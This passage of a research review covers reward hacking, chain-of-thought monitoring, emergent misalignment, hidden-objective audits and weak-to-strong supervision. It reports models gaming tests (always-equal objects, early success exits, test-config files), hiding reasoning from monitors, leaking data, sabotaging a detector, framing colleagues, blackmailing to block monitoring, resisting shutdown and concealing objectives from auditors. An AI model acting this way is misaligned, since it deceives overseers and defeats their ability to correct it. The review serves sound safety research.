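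That proof concerns the very long run. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, with one visit a day, it would take roughly 370 years on average for B's share to reach 60%. The loop is faster when crime rates differ more or the system forgets old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and removing 1% of the balls each day. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting essentially all of them.

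A performance monitor would probably show excellent results for this system. Once all patrols go to one district, officers discover crimes only in that district, as the model predicted.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If discovered and reported crimes count equally, the equations give the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct figure. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, however often they see the police.

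The most direct remedy is to choose some patrols at random, so that their labels don't depend on the model. This can take many visits. For example, telling a 10% crime rate from an 11% one would take about 7,500 random visits to each district.

Another remedy corrects for how often police visit each district. Suppose officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in district A and 100 in district B, and find a crime on 10% of days in both. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by that district's share of patrols gives 100 for both. Ensign and colleagues used a version that randomly discards records from the more heavily patrolled district, and their simulations then moved towards the correct shares. The same filter helped with PredPol, a commercial policing program, and required no changes to the program.

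The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. A survey of crime victims could test that assumption because it doesn't rely on police records. The correction also can't estimate crime in a district that gets no patrols. Similarly, a bank can't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it could lend to a small random share of them to find out.

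### Tracking the proxy against an independent score

Since a rising proxy reward can come from an exploit, developers can plot it alongside a score that plays no part in training.

For computer code, monitoring can use a set of hidden tests. If a model's pass rate rises from 60% to 90% on the tests that supply its reward but falls from 55% to 40% on the hidden ones, it has probably learned to satisfy those particular reward tests. The hidden tests are less useful if the same person wrote both sets and misunderstood the task. Checking one grader against another has the same limitation. If both graders overrate long answers, both scores will rise as the answers get longer.

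People can review only a small share of the outputs, and exploits tend to be among the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose a checkpoint produces 1,000 outputs, and reviewers read 50 of the 100 with the highest reward and 50 of the other 900. They find 20 exploits in the first group and one in the second. Weighting each group's exploit rate by the group's size gives an estimated overall rate of 5.8%. A random sample of 100 would have given a similar estimate, but reviewers would have had only about six exploits to learn from instead of 21.

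If developers keep adjusting the reward until the hidden tests look good, those tests become as unreliable as any overused test set.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how far a reward and an independent score can separate. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. These are the results on 320 questions that were not used in training:

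| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, nearly all of it because of missing answers. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end of a response limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing with length past that limit. The model may therefore have run out of space before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not answering, and they trained only one model, once.

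The experiment therefore shows little about how training affects legal reasoning, but it is a good test of monitors. Regular accuracy checks would have detected the problem early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" during training, which gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It hardly changed, because guessing and not answering both average close to zero. On the 320 questions, its average would have been 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards. A developer who plotted only this score would have seen a nearly flat line while the model stopped answering, so the share of responses with an answer needs a separate plot.

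Another monitor scored how much a response looked like a lawyer's work, using the same three features as the reward. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and was then nearly the same for every response, so it couldn't help identify the wrong ones. A citation check was also too weak. It accepted all 12 case names that a program extracted from the trained model's responses to the smaller set, but it would accept any case name in which each party's name had at least three letters.

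### Reading the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of reward hacking. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, the monitor can catch the hack even when the reward and the hidden tests both miss it.

Recall is the share of hacking outputs that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest outputs that it flags. Both matter because hacking is often rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are hacks, recall is 85% and the false alarm rate is 5%. The monitor flags 85 hacks and 495 honest outputs, so about 15% of its flags are correct.

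Researchers often combine the two measures into a score called g-mean², which in its simplest form is recall × (1 − false alarm rate). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. A monitor with a low score can still have reliable flags. For example, one that catches 18% of hacks with no false alarms scores 0.18, which is lower than the 0.25 for flagging outputs by coin toss, even though all its flags are correct.

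#### Wrong rewards and uninformative reasoning

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a wrong reward makes this kind of monitoring harder. They trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a wrong one:

| Task | Correct reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit |
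| Judge two responses that people rated equally | Score them equally | Favour the one by Google's Gemini |
| Solve a programming problem | Pass all ten tests | Pass some tests but not all |

On average, the models trained on the wrong rewards hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the models trained on the correct rewards. A monitor that read only the question, the stated aim and the chain of thought flagged 18% of the hacking outputs.

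The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for and then did what the reward favoured. In the word-limit task, they sometimes reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote responses up to three times too long. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only when the chain of thought contained some evidence. On the judging task, the stronger of two monitors still averaged g-mean² scores of only 0.01 to 0.04.

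These rewards are much cruder than most real mistakes because they are given for doing the opposite of what the prompt asks. The monitor also couldn't see the final output, and a word-counting program would have caught every hack in the first task. But the experiment shows that a chain of thought can become a poor guide to a model's behaviour even when the reward depends only on the output.

Yan and Hewitt also propose a repair that doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the reward. A language model reads outputs from the first training run, along with their rewards, and suggests descriptions of what the reward favours. The developers add each description to an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that increases its reward the most. They then repeat the training with that description in half of the prompts and teach the model to produce the same reasoning without it.

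Recall rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms increased too. On the judging task, the monitor often flagged models trained on the correct reward, because their reasoning now mentioned giving equal scores regardless of quality.

The descriptions may be useful on their own. One was that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality", and a developer who read this could fix the reward immediately. They can also be misleading. For two of the three models, the correct programming reward was described as favouring familiar-looking solutions over valid alternatives, when it only ran the tests.

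### Penalising what the monitor finds

Training against a monitor, for example by lowering the reward whenever it flags a chain of thought, can teach models to hide their reasoning while they continue to misbehave. Yan and Hewitt cite several groups that found this, including Baker and colleagues (2025).

The exponential tilting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are hacks mentioned in the chain of thought, 0.2% are hacks not mentioned there, and the rest are honest. Honest outputs get a reward of 0.5 and hacks get 1, unless the developers reduce the reward for mentioned hacks to 0. A lower λ again means a weaker KL penalty.

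| | Hacks without the reduction | Recall without it | Hacks with the reduction | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.2% | 91% | 2.2% | 91% |
| λ = 0.25 | 14% | 91% | 1.8% | 15% |
| λ = 0.125 | 55% | 91% | 10% | 0.3% |

Reducing the reward leads to fewer hacks, but the monitor misses nearly all of the remaining ones, and they become common again with further training. If the developers leave the reward unchanged, hacks become more frequent, but the monitor still catches most of them, so the developers can find and correct the flaw in the reward.

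For this reason, OpenAI tries not to show the chain of thought to the graders that set rewards, but it accidentally did so in some training runs for recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier OpenAI report, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not appear to meaningfully harm monitoring.

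OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors: one that reads the chain of thought, one that reads only the model's actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. Astra scored lower than Sol with the chain-of-thought monitor and generally with the monitor that reads everything, but higher with the monitor that reads only actions and outputs. The main reason for the lower scores was that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, much of the gap disappeared.

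The higher score for actions is only partly good news. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra scored better because it hid them in conspicuous places, while Sol used subtler methods.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI told models to do things like alternate capital and lowercase letters while they reasoned. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra got better at this during reinforcement learning. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to evade a monitor, and Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to try.

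OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and it is still looking for the cause of the increased control. Yan and Hewitt's experiments suggest that rewarding only outputs can make reasoning less informative, but nobody has shown that this happened with Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

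### Scoring a model that cheats

Undetected reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

The model often cheated. In one case, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The result depends on how one scores these attempts:

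| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the figures differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

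Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a pass by any means. Under all three treatments, cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success.

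METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, but warned that if a future model showed much less of it, that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since had both Sol and the later model Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 73 serious violations by Sol and 34 by Astra. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would roughly halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI reports no drop in recall that large, and its tests suggest that many highly destructive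 actions are visible without the chain of thought.

Reviewing random unflagged tasks would test this directly, but it would take many reviews. If the monitor had missed another 34 violations by Astra, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks would have slightly less than a 50% chance of containing at least one. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor flags takes fewer reviews, but it measures recall only for the kinds of violation planted.

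## Does training on a wrong reward change behaviour outside the task?

A developer who knows that a coding reward is faulty may miss some of its effects by checking only the model's coding. The same network also answers medical questions and reads people's email, and training on one task can change how it does the others.

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds in unrelated situations.

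### Training on harmless exploits

Insecure code can hurt people, so a model trained on it might learn to be harmful. Taylor, Chua and colleagues used milder training data in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected over a thousand short dialogues in which a user sets a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explains how they will grade it. The assistant then exploits the grading method. For instance, if the grader counts keywords, the answer might consist almost entirely of keywords. The researchers filtered out harmful examples and trained two GPT-4.1 models and two Qwen3 models to imitate the rest.

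The trained models also exploited graders in new settings. When they could choose who would grade them, they tended to choose someone who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1's behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and took steps to avoid being shut down.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also found emergent misalignment after training on this kind of data, but not after training on similar examples without the exploits. They found it again with an even more innocent dataset, in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Harmless-looking behaviour other than reward hacking can therefore spread in this way.

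All these models imitated examples that someone else had written. In reinforcement learning, a model would learn the exploits from its own outputs.

### Anthropic's coding tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested that case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. It could do this in three ways:

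- Return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.
- End the program with a success code before the tests run.
- Add a configuration file that makes the testing software report every test as passed.

The researchers told the model about these exploits, either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and posts) that described them. Reinforcement learning then made the model use them often.

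The model was tested for misalignment in six other settings. Some were plain questions, for example about its goals. Others gave it a job and an opportunity to do harm. In one, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The test is whether it fabricates a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitor that detects misaligned AI.

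Misalignment rose on all six tests at about the time the model learned to exploit the reward. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, the model reasoned about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human preferences and chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-style tests but was still misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

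### Replications with open models

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released the model or the training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and public programming problems. They used the same three exploits and adapted versions of the same six tests.

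Their models learned to exploit the reward in most runs, but the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. These are some of the most misaligned runs:

| Model and source of the exploits | Questions from Betley's team | Questions about alignment | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
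| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, both | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% | 14.8% |

The averages imply that the two tests not shown contributed almost nothing. The 12.8% average understates the problem, because this model framed an innocent person in 65 of 100 conversations, and the plain questions would hardly have revealed this behaviour.

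Some of the rise in misalignment had other causes. Training on the synthetic documents increased misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. One Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when trained on tasks with the exploits disabled. The original graders had also counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter one.

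Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made wrong, so that only an exploit could pass. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to exploit the tests. It stayed low when the model trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. They studied only one model and one set of tasks. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites another replication in open models, in which reinforcement learning with a language-model grader caused more misalignment than imitating a matched set of examples.

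However, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored about zero on nearly all of Anthropic's tests after learning, without synthetic documents, to exploit a wide range of coding tasks. So learning to exploit a reward sometimes changes unrelated behaviour, but nobody can yet predict when. Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn from ordinary text to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour in general. If so, the effect may depend on whether a model treats the exploit as cheating.

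### Inoculation prompting

This idea suggests an easy remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers include an instruction in the training prompts that permits or requests the flawed behaviour, then remove that instruction when people use the model.

In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters learns both habits. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. They argue that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to change the model's general preference for English. Nothing in the prompt makes capitals more likely, so the model learns to use them as a habit.

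In Anthropic's experiment, a one-line change to the prompt reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still exploited the reward more than 99% of the time. When Jose and Stastny told their model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to exploit the tests. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that emergent misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.3% or less in an experiment with three smaller models.

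Golechha and colleagues did not see this benefit. When they tried six prompts, models trained with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment on two of the evaluations. They later agreed with a commenter that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make this part of their work hard to interpret.

The prompt's wording matters. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing the flaw worked, while a similar one that left it out did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that the best prompts make the model show the unwanted behaviour before training. It also reports that many prompts fail to do so, perhaps because the model refuses. A developer can check in a few minutes, before training, whether a prompt produces the behaviour.

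Part of the measured benefit may come from the change of prompt itself. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a model trained with one fixed prompt can tie everything it learns to that prompt, including the skills the developer wants, so removing the prompt weakens all of it. Rewording the prompt many times during training reduces this problem. Irrelevant prompts failed in the experiments by Tan's team, which suggests that the change of prompt isn't the whole explanation.

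An inoculated model still passes tests without solving the problems, so the developer still has to fix the reward. Even when inoculation suppresses a bad behaviour, it may not teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely corrected those claims.

#### Changing what the model says about reward hacking

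Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own exploits.

After reinforcement learning, however, the model was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, which is the opposite of what interviewing it before this training would have suggested. On a combined score, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without documents ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

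### Misalignment that needs a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several remedies, including inoculation, can leave a model behaving well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the same questions included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even though only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

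Ten answers in the code format would have had about a 92% chance of revealing the problem, while a hundred in the ordinary format would have had at most a one-in-three chance. This difference matters for faulty rewards because the faulty tasks are usually only part of a much larger training run.

Later training on good examples did not remove the trigger. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard tests but still fail when the prompt had features of code.

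With inoculation, the training prompt becomes a trigger for the unwanted behaviour, as do harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested only imitation, so their rates may not apply to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which probably has both features.

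The triggers can be ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that marks unsafe training examples with an invented "quarantine" token. Telling the finished model that it was in a sandbox raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.38, and telling it that it was in a simulation raised the score to 0.43.

### Can auditors find what a flawed reward taught?

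These tests check for behaviour that someone has already thought of. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an unknown objective.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes a model that was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model was then trained to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. It also exploited biases left out of the second stage. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, including in ways that users would not want.

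Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

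With only four teams, the experiment can't separate the value of access from each team's skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases outright. A real faulty reward comes with no such documents, although auditors could still read its code and its highest-scoring outputs.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Before they trained it to hide its objective, an automated interviewer could get it to confess. Afterwards, it almost never confessed, even when the interviewer knew the objective. Having it complete a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour also failed, although this had worked on Anthropic's model in 11.4% of attempts. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model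 exploited a bias, but they are not sure that it would have led an auditor to the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of how often audits succeed, planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and had a language-model agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58% with its best tool, which had the model complete many varied text fragments. Most of this gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then been trained hard to conceal it.

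The test behind these success rates was lenient. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success. It also knew that there was something to find, so the results don't show how often it would report a problem in a normal model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skills. Many of them had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the test's automatic scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

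That resembles reward hacking, but it doesn't establish that a faulty training reward caused the attack. The investigation covered what the agents did and wrote during the test, not earlier incidents in training. Better evidence would come from retraining the model with and without the suspected rewards and giving both versions the same impossible tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

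### Tests to run after a model has exploited a reward

Once developers know that a model has learned to exploit a reward, they should also test its behaviour outside the task. They need to compare it with a model trained from the same starting point on the same tasks, but with the loophole closed. Otherwise, they may blame the reward for changes that any further training would have caused. Each version needs several training runs, as with the random-reward control.

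Evaluators should then test both versions in situations where the model can act and has something to gain from deceiving or harming someone. They should publish a separate failure rate for each situation, because an average can hide that a model frames colleagues in one of them. Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. If 100 conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

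Developers should repeat these tests with features of the faulty task added to the prompt, such as its file names, answer format and system instructions. If they trained with an inoculation prompt, they should also test with that prompt, some rewordings of it and its opposite. After any later safety training, they should rerun all the tests, including those in which the model acts as an agent.

The tests should also look like real use. When Golechha and colleagues told one misaligned model that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to behave well. They tested only two models this way and are not confident in the result, but it is a reason to keep hints of evaluation out of the test prompts.

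If these tests find a difference between the two versions, or if the model will have access to important systems, an audit is worth doing. The auditors should get the reward code, the training data and the model itself, because talking to the model may not reveal an objective it has learned to hide.

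## How can a model be checked when nobody can supply correct answers?

An audited sample is only useful if the person checking it is more reliable than the labels. When the checker makes the same mistakes as the labeller, the audit confirms the wrong labels. For some tasks, nobody can judge the output, or judging it takes too long. For example, a company can't have an engineer spend a week checking every program its model writes.

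### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The study used two tasks with known answers but hid the answers from the evaluators.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

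The researchers trained the models with rewards that imitated human judgement. For reading, they used one reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and another fitted to general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
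|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so they weren't being careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

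Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). The code cut the reading passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the passages. Under these conditions a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

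Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the chat-preference reward, full passages, a newer model and chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

The original experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Its human measurements still matter for validation, because approval rose by 6 to 14 points while accuracy hardly changed. A developer with only the approval figures would have reported an improvement and had no reason to look for the bug in the code.

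### Learning from a weaker teacher

Hiding known answers is also the basis of weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what happens when people train a model that is more capable than they are. A small model takes the place of the people:

1. Train a small model on true labels.
2. Have the small model label new cases, and train a large model on those labels.
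3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three models' accuracies on true labels:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on true labels − small model).

If the small model is right on 60% of cases, and the large model is right on 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on true labels, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

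When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, they typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They recovered more when they added a loss term that increases GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions. The research group EleutherAI tried several variants and found possible signs of a consistent improvement only with a loss of this kind.

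A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training, but it may still reproduce the teacher's systematic mistakes.

The PGR can't be calculated without true labels, and using the teacher's labels instead would give misleading results. In the example, a student that copied all of the teacher's mistakes would match 100% of the teacher's labels, while a perfect student would match only 60%.

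A weak-to-strong experiment therefore validates a training method on stand-in tasks, not the model in use. That model's developers must assume that the method works equally well on a task without known answers. That assumption can fail when the data change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photograph. The size of the gap between the models can matter too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains from its method when a model with 7 billion parameters learned from another of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion. If that pattern is general, results from small gaps will overstate how well the method works when people supervise a far more capable model.

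#### A PGR of 0.97

The highest PGR reported in 2026 came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

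The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and built on it. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming data, agents ran the code to see which solutions worked, which required neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge.

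The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it, so these tricks don't fully explain the 0.97. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences worked poorly, and it was the only one they tried.

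### Labels from the model itself

Unsupervised elicitation dispenses with the teacher. It assumes that a pretrained model already has a concept such as mathematical correctness and only needs to apply it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

U = α Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions.

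Here x<sub>i</sub> is a case, y<sub>i</sub> is its proposed label, P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label, and α is a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true".

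The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, repairing any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

This method worked as well as training on true labels for school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. It guessed whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. But its labels were no better than guesses when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way of knowing about this preference.

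Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4 with a reward model built this way. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with true labels.

#### When something else stands out more than the truth

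Labels can be perfectly consistent with each other because they all describe the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to expose this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several unsupervised methods, including one similar to the search above that uses less compute, as well as methods that train only on easy cases.

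In one test, a model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, perhaps because these features stand out less to the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

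The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. A developer therefore couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the questions the model can't answer.

Even these results make some of the methods look better than they are. An unsupervised method may separate true statements from false ones without identifying which group is true, so Canavan and colleagues used the true labels to decide. They warn that in real use, where no such labels exist, a method could fail unnoticed until it does serious harm.

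### Did the model learn the truth or the labeller?

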